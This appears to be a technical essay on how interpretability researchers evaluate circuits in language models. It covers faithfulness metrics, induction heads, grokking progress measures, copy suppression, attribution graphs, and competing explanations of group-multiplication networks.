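The names of options can also hide choices. CircuitKIT can search for individual neurons, but its default "MLP neuron" is one of the dimensions through which an MLP layer reads from and writes to the residual stream. Most interpretability researchers use the term for the hidden units inside the layer, and there are usually four times as many of these. Seth and colleagues also provide an option for the hidden units, so two studies that both report "neuron-level" circuits may have divided the model differently.

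Studies can use the same task name but run different experiments. For IOI, Wang and colleagues corrupted sentences by using three unrelated names, while Hanna and colleagues changed only the second mention of the subject. When Zhang and Nanda tried the latter method, they missed most of the Name Mover Heads. For greater-than, Hanna and colleagues compared the probabilities of later and earlier years, while Zhang and Nanda compared logits, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable.

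### What CircuitKIT evaluates

CircuitKIT has six categories of evaluation:

| Category | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Causal patching | how well the circuit performs when every edge outside it carries corrupted values |
| Ablation faithfulness | how well it performs when everything outside it is at zero or at a mean |
| Stability | whether searches on different samples of prompts choose and rank the same parts |
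| Robustness | whether the patching score survives paraphrases, distracting sentences and other changes to the prompts |
| Baseline comparison | whether the circuit beats random circuits, and circuits with the largest weights, of the same size |
| Generalisation | whether the circuit also works on a related task, such as IOI with two-sentence contexts |

An optional seventh category measures whether modifying the model through the circuit has a consistent effect when the search is repeated. None of these categories tests an explanation of what each part of the circuit does, and neither do MIB's two scores.

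The first two categories both use normalised faithfulness, with the corrupted run's score as the zero point. With causal patching, an empty circuit also scores zero, because corrupting every edge reproduces the corrupted run. With zero or mean ablation, an empty circuit may perform better or worse than the corrupted run, so comparing the two categories' scores directly can be misleading.

Seth and colleagues tested six search methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. EAP-GP is a version of EAP-IG that adapts the path between the two inputs to the model, and CD-T splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts without using gradients. The last column compares each method's 15 highest-ranked components with 15 heads from the published circuit.

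| Method | Causal patching | Zero ablation | Published heads among the top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 |

The three versions of EAP score very differently under zero ablation but are indistinguishable under causal patching. ACDC's poor scores are partly due to the set-up, which required a fixed number of components, whereas ACDC returns a variable number of edges. CD-T scored well on both tests, although its top 15 components included 12 MLP layers and none of the published heads. This is not necessarily evidence of a different mechanism, because Wang and colleagues never ablated the MLP layers when they tested their circuit. Their list of heads is therefore a poor standard for judging a method that also ranks MLP layers.

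A high score also means little without the circuit's size. In Llama-3.2-1B, an EAP-IG circuit scored 1.00 on IOI under causal patching, but it contained 371 of the model's 528 components. With the other 30% set to zero, it scored 0.35.

### The evidence on reuse

The same tasks recur in the papers behind these tools. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on IOI, greater-than, docstring completion, induction and two compiled Tracr models, and Shi and colleagues later ran their statistical tests on circuits for the same six tasks. Syed and colleagues used the first three. Hanna and colleagues used IOI and greater-than and added four more: subject–verb agreement, gender bias, matching capitals to countries, and naming a word's category. All six of their tasks are among CircuitKIT's 16 built-in tasks, which also include broader benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

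This overlap shows how tasks pass from one influential paper to the next, but not how common they are across the field. Hanna and colleagues call GPT-2 small the model researchers most often study for circuits, and Miller and colleagues call the IOI circuit the most studied in a language model. Both are informed judgements that don't rest on a count.

Reviews don't always give a better estimate. Sawant and Krejčí searched Google Scholar and a preprint server, screened titles and abstracts, and then assessed the full texts. For each paper, they recorded the model type and size, the technique, and whether the code was public. These categories are useful for a count, but the review gave priority to influential work and to papers from 2025 and 2026, so its sample can't show how often circuit studies in general use a particular tool or task. It is unclear whether anyone has counted this in a representative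 sample.

### What reuse gains and loses

When two search methods use the same model, prompts, metric and ablation, researchers can attribute a difference in their results to the methods. Familiar tasks also come with matched clean and corrupted prompts and a reference circuit. Conmy and colleagues needed such a circuit to measure how much the choice of metric affected ACDC's recovery of known edges.

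Researchers with limited tools found the reference circuits, and Conmy and colleagues warn that these circuits probably include unnecessary edges and leave out more important ones. The published IOI circuit has 1,041 edges, so it could easily contain both kinds of error. A better search method could therefore score lower for finding edges that the original researchers missed.

Results on one familiar task may also not hold on others. Hanna and colleagues compared EAP with their own method, EAP-IG. On IOI, the two methods with logit difference produced similarly unfaithful circuits. EAP-IG did clearly better on greater-than and capitals, and much better on subject–verb agreement and word categories.

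The range of tasks is narrow for practical reasons. Hanna and colleagues chose simple tasks that GPT-2 small could do and left out several that were too hard. For the word-category task, they also excluded prompts on which the model didn't clearly favour the right answers, leaving 198. These choices make the behaviour easier to study, but the resulting circuits represent cases in which the model succeeds. The docstring model has no MLP layers, so researchers can't use it to test how well a method handles them.

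The three most familiar tasks also have short prompts and answers that researchers can score from the next token. Many behaviours don't fit that format. For example, CircuitKIT uses its instruction-following test only to evaluate modified models, because Seth and colleagues found no natural pair of clean and corrupted prompts for it.

CircuitKIT lets researchers use their own data, but by default it discards any pair of clean and corrupted prompts that differ in token count. EAP and EAP-IG need equal lengths because they compare activations position by position. When Seth and colleagues studied how Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct refuses harmful requests, this filter left 265 of their 334 pairs. The circuit they found recovered 85% of the difference in refusal between harmful and harmless requests under causal patching. Under zero ablation, however, the circuit on its own favoured complying with the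 harmful requests.

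## When do researchers build a measure of their own?

Most of the scores described so far compare two specified answers or compare a circuit's output with the full model's. Some claims about circuits fit neither comparison. For example, "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" has 58 correct continuations, from 42 to 99, and a logit difference between any two of the hundred possible years ignores the other 98. An attention head's role may be to attend to the right earlier word, a step that has no output of its own. A mechanism may also develop over thousands of training steps before the network's test loss changes.

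In such cases researchers often design a new measure. A task-adapted measure scores the behaviour using only the model's inputs and outputs. A hypothesis-based measure assumes the mechanism under test. For example, researchers can keep only the parts of a network's output that the proposed algorithm would produce, then score how well the network performs.

A task-adapted measure may describe the behaviour badly, but it doesn't depend on a hypothesis about how the model produces that behaviour. A measure based on such a hypothesis can detect things that no output metric can, but a high score may be partly a result of how the measure is defined. Researchers therefore need to support it with evidence that doesn't depend on the same assumptions.

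### Greater-than: many right answers

The greater-than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), which Hanna worked on before leading the work on EAP-IG. They generated sentences like the one about the war, using 120 nouns for things that have a duration and start years ending in 02 to 98. They left out years that GPT-2 small reads as a single token, such as 1700, because the model would not normally see "17" followed by "00" as separate tokens.

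They scored the output with two formulas, where YY is the last two digits of the start year and p(y) is the probability of the two-digit year y:

probability difference = sum of p(y) for all y > YY − sum of p(y) for all y ≤ YY

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

Suppose the start year is 1741, and the model gives a total probability of 0.80 to the years 42–99 and 0.10 to the years 00–41. The probability difference is 0.70. If the year 42 gets 0.05 and the year 40 gets 0.01, the cutoff sharpness is 0.04.

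The second formula makes up for a weakness in the first. A model that always answered "99" would get a perfect probability difference without using the start year, but its cutoff sharpness would be 0 for every start year except 98. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that "greater than" doesn't imply a sharp cutoff, but they included cutoff sharpness to check that the output depends on the start year.

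GPT-2 small scored 81.7% for probability difference and 6.0% for cutoff sharpness on 10,000 sentences. To test their circuit, the researchers gave the rest of the model corrupted sentences with a start year ending in 01. This gave a probability difference of 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's, and raised the cutoff sharpness to 8%. Corrupting the circuit and leaving the rest intact gave a probability difference of −36.6%. A low score in the first test or a high one in the second would have counted against the circuit. Other circuits of similar size and location scored very low if they contained none of the proposed attention heads or none of the proposed MLP layers.

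The probability difference counts every later year as equally correct, but GPT-2's probabilities drop 15–20 years after the start year, perhaps because the model has learned how long wars and dynasties usually last. The formula includes no assumption about how the model compares two numbers, so the evidence for a mechanism had to come from other analyses. The circuit's attention heads attend to the start year and pass it on. Hanna and colleagues translated the outputs of MLP layers 9 and 10 directly into logits and found that these layers raise the logits of years after the start year.

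The inputs to the MLP layers arrange the years in order, but removing the dimensions that held this arrangement barely changed the model's performance. This gave little support to another part of the explanation, the plausible idea that the model uses the arrangement to compare years.

The measure also can't show that GPT-2 understands the comparison. Given "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the model should predict an earlier year. Instead, it uses the same circuit and predicts a later one, so a high probability difference on such sentences means the model is wrong.

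Later tests showed that many of the circuit's edges were unnecessary, and ACDC recovered the circuit poorly when it used the task's own metric to search. A metric that works well for evaluating a finished circuit may therefore work poorly for finding one.

### Induction heads: an internal step

Language models predict later words in a text better than earlier ones because they have more context. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) called this improvement in-context learning and asked whether induction heads produce most of it. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text, the head raises B's logit when A appears again.

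No output metric can identify such a head, because the same prediction could come from other parts of the model. They therefore scored each head on two properties:

- **Prefix matching.** The researchers take 25 random tokens and repeat the sequence four times. The score is the average attention from each token to the tokens that came right after its earlier occurrences.
- **Copying.** They calculate how much the head's output directly raises each token's logit. The score compares the rise for the attended token with the rise for all the tokens in the sample. It runs from −1, if the head raises only other tokens, to 1, if it raises only the attended one.

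Suppose the sequence is "cat, red, sky, cat, red, sky". At the second "cat", an induction head attends to the first "red". At the second "red", it attends to the first "sky", and at the second "sky", to the second "cat". If it gives these targets 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 of its attention, its prefix-matching score is the average, 0.8. Random tokens matter because, in ordinary text, a head could attend to a plausible next word without using the repetition.

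The definitions of the two scores already include part of the proposed mechanism, namely where the head should attend and what it should do with the information there. A high score shows that a head behaves this way on random sequences, but not that in-context learning on ordinary text depends on that head.

Olsson and colleagues tested that larger claim in several ways. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th token of a text. In models with at least two layers, this drop grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, and heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same short period. One-layer models, in which an ordinary induction head can't form, showed neither change. But both changes could have come from models learning to combine information across layers at that point, which would help induction heads and other mechanisms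 alike.

For a stronger test, the researchers changed the architecture so that each head could mix information about the previous token into how it recognises the current one, which makes an induction head possible in a single layer. If induction heads drive in-context learning, this change should make one-layer models develop it and deeper models develop it earlier, and both happened.

Ablations gave the most direct evidence. In small models without MLP layers, they suggested that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The researchers ran no ablations on their large models, so the evidence there is mainly correlational, as they acknowledge. In one small model with MLP layers, removing one of the induction heads had the opposite effect on in-context learning from the one expected.

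The researchers compared both scores with measures calculated mainly from the weights of small models without MLP layers, and found that they correlated well. The copying measure used only the weights, while the prefix-matching measure also used an example text to identify earlier heads that attend to the previous token. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described another check, on two-layer models. Redwood researchers replaced an induction head's attention with an idealised pattern that attended only to the first token and to exact matches. This recovered about 65% of the loss caused by ablating the head, which suggests that the simple description covers most but not all of what these heads do. Allowing for longer matches recovered another 10%.

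The scores soon became standard tools. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) applied them to OPT-66B, a much larger model, and found that heads that mattered little for the tasks it tested also had low prefix-matching scores. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) calculated the copying score from a head's weights instead of its activations, so two papers can report a "copying score" that was calculated differently.

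*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses prefix matching alone, on the grounds that less relevant heads also copy. Without a copying score, however, this measure can mistake other heads for induction heads. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These heads attend to the token that should come next but lower its logit, and only the copying score distinguishes them from induction heads.

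A head's high score also doesn't guarantee that ablating it will do much damage. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found a head with a prefix-matching score of at least 0.869 in each of eight small models, where a random head would score about 0.011. It then ablated the top head in each model and compared the drop in performance on a copying task with the drop from ablating 24 random heads. The effect was significant in three models, including OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, but weak or non-significant in the GPT-2 family. In Pythia-70M, ablating the MLP layer at the same depth did more damage than ablating the head. Other induction heads may have compensated for the missing one, since the experiment removed only one head at a time.

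### Modular addition: a change during training

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113). They trained it on 30% of all possible pairs. It soon got those right but failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it learned to answer nearly all of them. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Test loss stays high throughout the delay, so it can't show whether the network is making progress.

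They first worked out what the finished network does. It represents each number as an angle and adds the angles, much as the hand of a clock does. The logit for a candidate answer c is roughly a sum of waves:

logit(c) ≈ sum over the key frequencies k of α(k) × cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Here a and b are the inputs and α(k) is the strength of each wave. Every wave peaks at the right answer, where a + b − c is 0 or a multiple of 113. One wave alone doesn't reliably distinguish the right answer from wrong ones. For example, the wave with k = 14 also reaches 0.998 when the answer is off by 8. But the wave with k = 35 is −0.990 there, so the two nearly cancel. The trained network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

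They then defined two measures for any checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from some point in training:

- Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves at the five key frequencies. It falls when the wave algorithm can do the task alone.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing only those waves. It rises when the network stops relying on memorised answers, because memorisation should be spread over many frequencies and survive the removal of five.

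| Phase | Passes through the data | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network was therefore building the general algorithm long before its test loss improved. The loss improved suddenly when the training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

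Both measures are hypothesis-based, because the five frequencies come from the finished network. Barez and colleagues say that researchers usually derive progress measures at the end of training and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The choice of frequencies nearly guarantees a low restricted loss and a high excluded loss at the end of training, but it doesn't determine when the two measures start to change. If restricted loss had stayed flat until test loss dropped, that would have been evidence against gradual formation.

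The evidence for the algorithm itself was unusually strong, and much of it came from the weights and activations:

- The weights from the MLP neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of waves at the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of their size.
- A formula using a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons.
- Removing all the other frequencies from the logits lowered the loss by 70%, while removing the directions that the neurons use for the five key frequencies raised it to 5.27, worse than giving every answer the same probability.

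Any of these results could have contradicted the proposed algorithm. The ablations are especially informative because they test both parts of the claim, that the chosen frequencies are necessary and that the rest do nothing useful in the trained network.

The sum of the squared weights, which is calculated without using the five frequencies, also supported the timing. It fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. Four more networks trained from different random starting points went through the same phases, although each ended up with its own three or four frequencies.

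Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are specific to small networks on one task and can't predict when the jump will happen. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the approach to other group operations, where researchers later disputed the mechanism.

### Copy suppression: one head across all text

The measures above concern a task or a type of sequence. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) wanted to explain what attention head 10.7 does across GPT-2 small's whole training distribution. The head is one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit, and Wang and colleagues had only guessed at what these heads are for.

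They argue that the head corrects mistaken copying. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the right word, "war", more likely.

No standard metric says how much of a head's work fits such a description, since different words are right or wrong in every sentence. They therefore removed everything from the head's direct effect on the output except copy suppression:

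1. For each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that same token's logit.
2. They kept this part only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly. For the rest, they substituted averages.

They compared the result with mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect:

effect explained = 1 − (KL divergence with only copy suppression kept / KL divergence with the head mean-ablated)

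Both divergences measure the distance from the unaltered model's output, averaged over ordinary web text. If ablating the head gave 0.100 nats and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.023, the formula would give 77%. The actual result was 76.9%.

This figure depends heavily on how they measured the effect and how strictly they defined the mechanism:

| Test | Share of the head's effect explained |
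|---|---|
| KL divergence, as above | 76.9% |
| Average change in loss | 82% |
| Average size of the change in loss, ignoring its direction | 45% |
| KL divergence, with attention recalculated only from how strongly the model predicts each earlier token | 25% |
| The same, with related words included and two fitted numbers for every token in the vocabulary | 61% |

The second row is higher than the third partly because gains and losses can cancel in an average. The head makes nearly as many predictions worse as it makes better, and the explanation accounts for less than half of the change in loss on individual predictions. KL divergence gives little weight to changes in very unlikely tokens, but these changes can still affect the loss when one of those tokens is correct.

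The last two rows test the account of where the head attends and leave the head's output unrestricted. The rise from 25% to 61% is weaker support than it appears because the second version has about 100,000 fitted numbers, although McDougall and colleagues did evaluate it on text they had not used for fitting.

They also applied the main formula to every head in the last three layers. Head 10.7 scored highest, but many other heads scored above 50%, though few of them are thought to suppress copying. The procedure therefore preserves much of the effect of many unrelated heads, so head 10.7's 76.9% needs to be compared with their scores rather than with zero. If several of them had matched head 10.7, the formula would have offered almost no evidence for copy suppression.

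The researchers also examined the head's weights, which makes the case for the mechanism stronger than this comparison alone does. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes the head lower that token's logit enough to place it among the ten most suppressed. For 95.7%, a prediction of the token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other. These calculations don't use the effect-explained formula, and either could have contradicted the hypothesis. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time.

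The explanation also helps explain why, in the IOI task, the model partly recovers when researchers ablate the Name Mover Heads. If head 10.7 suppresses copied names, this ablation should leave it with less to suppress, and so raise the right name's logit. The two negative heads together accounted for 39% of the recovery. The backup heads worked differently, so copy suppression explains only part of it.

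### Attribution graphs: circuits made of learned features

Newer work often builds circuits from learned features instead of heads and MLP layers. These features are units that are active on few inputs and often correspond to a recognisable concept. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to imitate a model's MLP layers using such features. They replaced the MLP layers with this network to make a replacement model. An attribution graph shows how its features affect one another and the output on a single prompt.

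The researchers used a familiar kind of score for the first step, measuring how often the replacement model and the original had the same top prediction. The best replacement for an 18-layer model agreed with it on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy cases but also the original model's mistakes.

This score is not useful for an individual graph. To study one prompt, researchers add a correction for every error the features make and hold the attention patterns fixed. By construction, the adjusted replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model, even if it works differently.

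They therefore needed a measure that a graph could still fail, which they call mechanistic faithfulness. In this hypothesis-based test, they alter a feature's activity in the original model and compare the resulting changes in other features and in the output with the changes the graph predicts. The changes generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs' predictions, with some deviations.

The test covers only part of the mechanism. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends.

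The graphs are also too large to read in full, so researchers prune them. With the default settings, a pruned graph has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour, so it needs its own score.

### What makes a new measure defensible

Researchers who build a new measure should give a reason for it that someone could dispute. If a task has many right answers, that is a good reason to add up probabilities over years, but it wouldn't justify leaving out the years on which a circuit does badly. When researchers have no strong reason for a detail of the measure, they should check whether their conclusions depend on it. Olsson and colleagues say they chose the 50th and 500th tokens somewhat arbitrarily, so they recalculated in-context learning with other positions and found that their conclusions held.

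The measure should also agree with a standard metric wherever both apply. For the greater-than task, accuracy can't show how much probability goes to wrong years, but it can confirm that the model does the task. GPT-2's top prediction was a valid year in every sentence Hanna and colleagues tested, as were 98.6% of its top five predictions. Restricted loss and test loss likewise both show that the finished network can add. But they differ during the long delay before grokking, when restricted loss is supposed to be informative, so their agreement at the end of training can't establish that restricted loss is right during the delay. The changes in the weights are more useful for checking that period.

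Finally, the measure's definition has to allow results that would count against the hypothesis, and researchers should look for them. One way is to remove an assumption and check whether the finding still holds. Nanda and colleagues also tried a version of excluded loss that doesn't require the finished network's frequencies. It removes each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and takes the highest resulting loss. The curves were broadly similar, so choosing the frequencies in hindsight had not created the pattern. But this version still assumes that the network uses waves to add numbers.

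## Can a measure built around an expected circuit confirm a wrong one?

It can, and the best-documented case involves networks similar to those that learned modular addition. Two research teams explained the same kind of network with different algorithms, and each explanation scored near-perfectly on its own team's measures. A third team later found both explanations incomplete.

### Three routes to false confirmation

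A measure may assume the mechanism it is supposed to test. Suppose researchers think a network recognises squares by counting corners, so they score each neuron by how closely its activation follows the number of corners. A neuron that counts sides would also get a perfect score, because a polygon has as many sides as corners. To tell the two apart, the researchers would need shapes with unequal numbers of sides and corners, such as the letter N, which has three strokes but two corners.

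Researchers may also pick the measure after trying several. If a wrong circuit has a 10% chance of passing any one test, it has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. Real metrics overlap, so the increase would be smaller, but the choice can still matter a lot. The IOI circuit, for example, scores nearly perfectly on average logit difference but poorly on agreement with the model's errors. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) explains that running only one test can still give an invalid result if researchers chose it after seeing the data.

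Researchers may use the same score to find a circuit and to judge it. Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affects some behaviour, so the measured effects are pure noise. The largest effect will still typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The head that produced it will look just as important if the researchers test it again on the same prompts, but not if they use fresh ones. If the metric misses some kinds of effect, though, using fresh prompts won't fix that.

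### A task with a known structure

The two teams studied group multiplication. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set. One element leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The permutations (rearrangements) of a row of objects form a group, and so do the hours on a clock under addition.

Swapping the first and third objects in the row 1 2 3 4 gives 3 2 1 4, and then reversing the row gives 4 1 2 3. Reversing first and then swapping gives 2 3 4 1. The order in which you apply permutations can therefore change the result, unlike the order in which you add numbers.

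In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks on several groups and looked most closely at the 120 permutations of five objects. The network for this group takes two permutations and has to identify the result of combining them. It turns each permutation into a list of numbers and feeds both lists to a hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs and replaces a negative sum with zero (an operation called ReLU). The network then computes a logit for each of the 120 possible answers.

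### The explanation from matrices

Chughtai and colleagues explained the network with representation theory. A representation, written ρ, assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. For hours on a clock, the matrices can be rotations. The simplest useful representation for permutations is the sign representation, which assigns +1 to a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number. The standard representation assigns a different 4×4 matrix to each of the 120 permutations.

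The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab), the matrix of the right answer.
3. For each candidate c, multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix of c's inverse and add up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum, the trace, is the candidate's logit.

If c is the right answer, the last multiplication gives the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. The wave algorithm for modular addition is a special case, because the trace of a 2×2 rotation matrix is twice the cosine of its angle.

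They offered four kinds of evidence from their main network:

- **Outputs.** The logits had a correlation of 0.767 with the traces from the standard representation and 0.509 with those from the sign representation, but none with those from the others. The two representations together explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.
- **Weights.** The same two representations accounted for nearly all of the input weights and 94% of the output weights.
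- **Neurons.** Only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons associated with the standard representation came from ρ(ab), but removing that part raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55.
- **Replacement.** Substituting the exact matrix entries for the neurons' activations lowered the loss by 70%.

All the representations of this group together fill the 120 available dimensions, so they would explain 100% of any weights, including random ones. The result is informative because two representations were enough to explain the weights, and those two fill only 17 of the dimensions.

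Chughtai and colleagues picked these two representations by their correlation with the logits, and their later measures tracked only representations picked this way. This is close to judging a circuit by the score used to find it. But the later measures used weights and activations rather than outputs, and the researchers reported how much was left unexplained, so a large remainder would have counted against their explanation.

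### The explanation from cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture and task but found a different algorithm, based on where individual objects end up.

Of the 24 permutations of four objects, six leave object 4 in last place. Combining any two of these six gives another of the six, so they form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. Sorting all 24 permutations by where object 4 ends up gives four sets of six, called the subgroup's cosets.

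In the networks trained on five objects, a typical neuron checks whether one object ends up in one place. For example, take a neuron that checks whether object 1 ends up in place 5:

1. The permutation applied first moves object 1 to some place. The neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for places 1 to 5.
2. The permutation applied second moves whatever is in some place to place 5. The neuron receives that place's number with the opposite sign.
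3. If the two places are the same, the numbers cancel and object 1 ends up in place 5. If they differ, the sum is not zero and object 1 ends up somewhere else.

Suppose the first permutation moves object 1 to place 2, and the second moves the object in place 3 to place 5. The neuron receives 2 and 0, so it fires, which rules out every answer with object 1 in place 5. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the network needs other neurons that make the same check with the signs reversed. Checking all 25 combinations of object and place is enough to identify the answer.

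Stander and colleagues designed a measure for this pattern:

coset concentration = sum of the variances within each coset / total variance

They applied it separately to what a neuron receives from each of the two inputs. A score of 0 means the neuron receives the same number for every permutation in a coset. For each neuron, they searched the group's subgroups (156 for five objects and 1,455 for six) for the one with the lowest score. In the 228 networks they trained, more than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, and the vast majority of those scored below 0.000001. Searching so many subgroups favours the hypothesis, but chance could not plausibly produce scores that low.

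They also removed the neurons that scored 1 or more. In 126 of the 128 networks trained on five objects, accuracy did not change.

### Which results separated the two explanations

Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied the proposed matrices, except for the sign representation. They argued that the rest of the earlier evidence fitted their own account equally well. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later objected to the claim that cosets explain the pattern in the weights (see table).

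| Result | Do matrices explain it? | Do cosets explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| The logits follow the traces of a few representations | yes | yes, because the number of cosets that two permutations share is correlated with the trace |
| Removing the parts named in the explanation ruins performance | yes | yes |
| Each neuron's weights belong to a single representation | yes | only partly, because cosets allow mixtures of representations |
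| Neurons receive nearly the same number throughout a coset | no | yes |
| Neurons for the same coset have similar output weights (average correlation 81.4%) | no | yes |

The coset account had a real advantage in the last two rows. For comparison, the average correlation was −0.2% between neurons whose subgroups were of the same type but kept different objects in place.

Stander and colleagues then ran interventions designed around their algorithm. For example, the algorithm depends on two numbers cancelling, so reversing the sign of one input should ruin the result, but reversing both should not. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the negative sums that ReLU erases. The loss fell, and they described this as a strange property that the matrix account doesn't predict.

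Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so these networks can't be using the coset algorithm. The table gives average accuracy over 128 networks of each kind.

| Intervention | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
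| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention had the same kind of effect in both columns. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss in both, from 0.0711 to 0.0045 for addition. Wu and colleagues explain this by writing ReLU(x) as (x + |x|)/2. They say that in the permutation networks, the x/2 terms cancel when summed over all the neurons, so switching to the absolute value doubles the useful signal.

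The interventions could have refuted the coset algorithm, but they offer little support for it because a network without cosets passes them too. The result that Stander and colleagues counted against the matrix account doesn't distinguish between the explanations.

### How the two accounts fit together

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. In the standard representation, the 120 matrices act on five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Each matrix only shuffles these vectors, just as turning or reflecting a tetrahedron shuffles its corners. They call such a collection of vectors a ρ-set. An input gives a neuron the position of one shuffled vector along a fixed direction.

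Both earlier findings follow from this. The numbers come from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues measured. All permutations that send a vector to the same place give the same number, and these permutations form a coset, as Stander and colleagues measured. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that any set of weights with both properties must come from a ρ-set. Neither property is enough alone. For example, the trace of the standard representation comes from one representation but isn't constant on cosets.

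Both measures had therefore detected something true about single neurons. Neither account fully explained how the neurons work together, which Wu and colleagues describe with this formula for one ρ-set:

logit(z) = − sum over all pairs b, b′ of [b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′] × ReLU[a · (b − b′)]

Here x and y are the inputs, z is a candidate answer, b and b′ are vectors in the ρ-set, and a is the fixed direction. If z is right, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the permutation that changes nothing, so the first bracket measures how similar b and b′ are. It is greatest when b and b′ are the same vector, but the second bracket is then zero, so the right answer avoids the largest penalties. With a wrong answer, the matrix can turn b′ into a different vector in the set, so some of those penalties apply.

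To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far the right answer's logit is above the others. It then calculates the maximum amount by which the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer's lead is larger than this maximum, the real network must get that input right.

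Wu and colleagues ran the programs on 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. The coset program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 0% for every network, which is no guarantee at all. The ρ-set program guaranteed 50.4% on average, with nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the others. It took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds to try every pair. They don't treat the 0% as refuting the coset explanation, because they may have made overly pessimistic assumptions when they turned it into a program.

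Where the ρ-set explanation failed, the network often turned out to really depart from it. For example, the direction a sometimes varied between neurons. Yet all 100 networks had both properties that the earlier teams had measured. A network could therefore score almost perfectly on either measure even though nobody could yet explain it.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this dispute to argue for a better reviewing system, noting that both original papers had passed peer review. They say differences in experimental method made the two explanations incomparable. That seems too strong, because both teams used the same architecture and task, and Wu and colleagues could state exactly how the two sets of findings were related. The bigger problem was that much of the evidence came from tests on which the two explanations agreed.

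### When the metric decides which components matter

The choice of metric can also change which components seem responsible for a behaviour. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much a model's loss falls over the course of a text. Many researchers use the same term for few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several worked examples of a task and the model has to solve another example. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two measures in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

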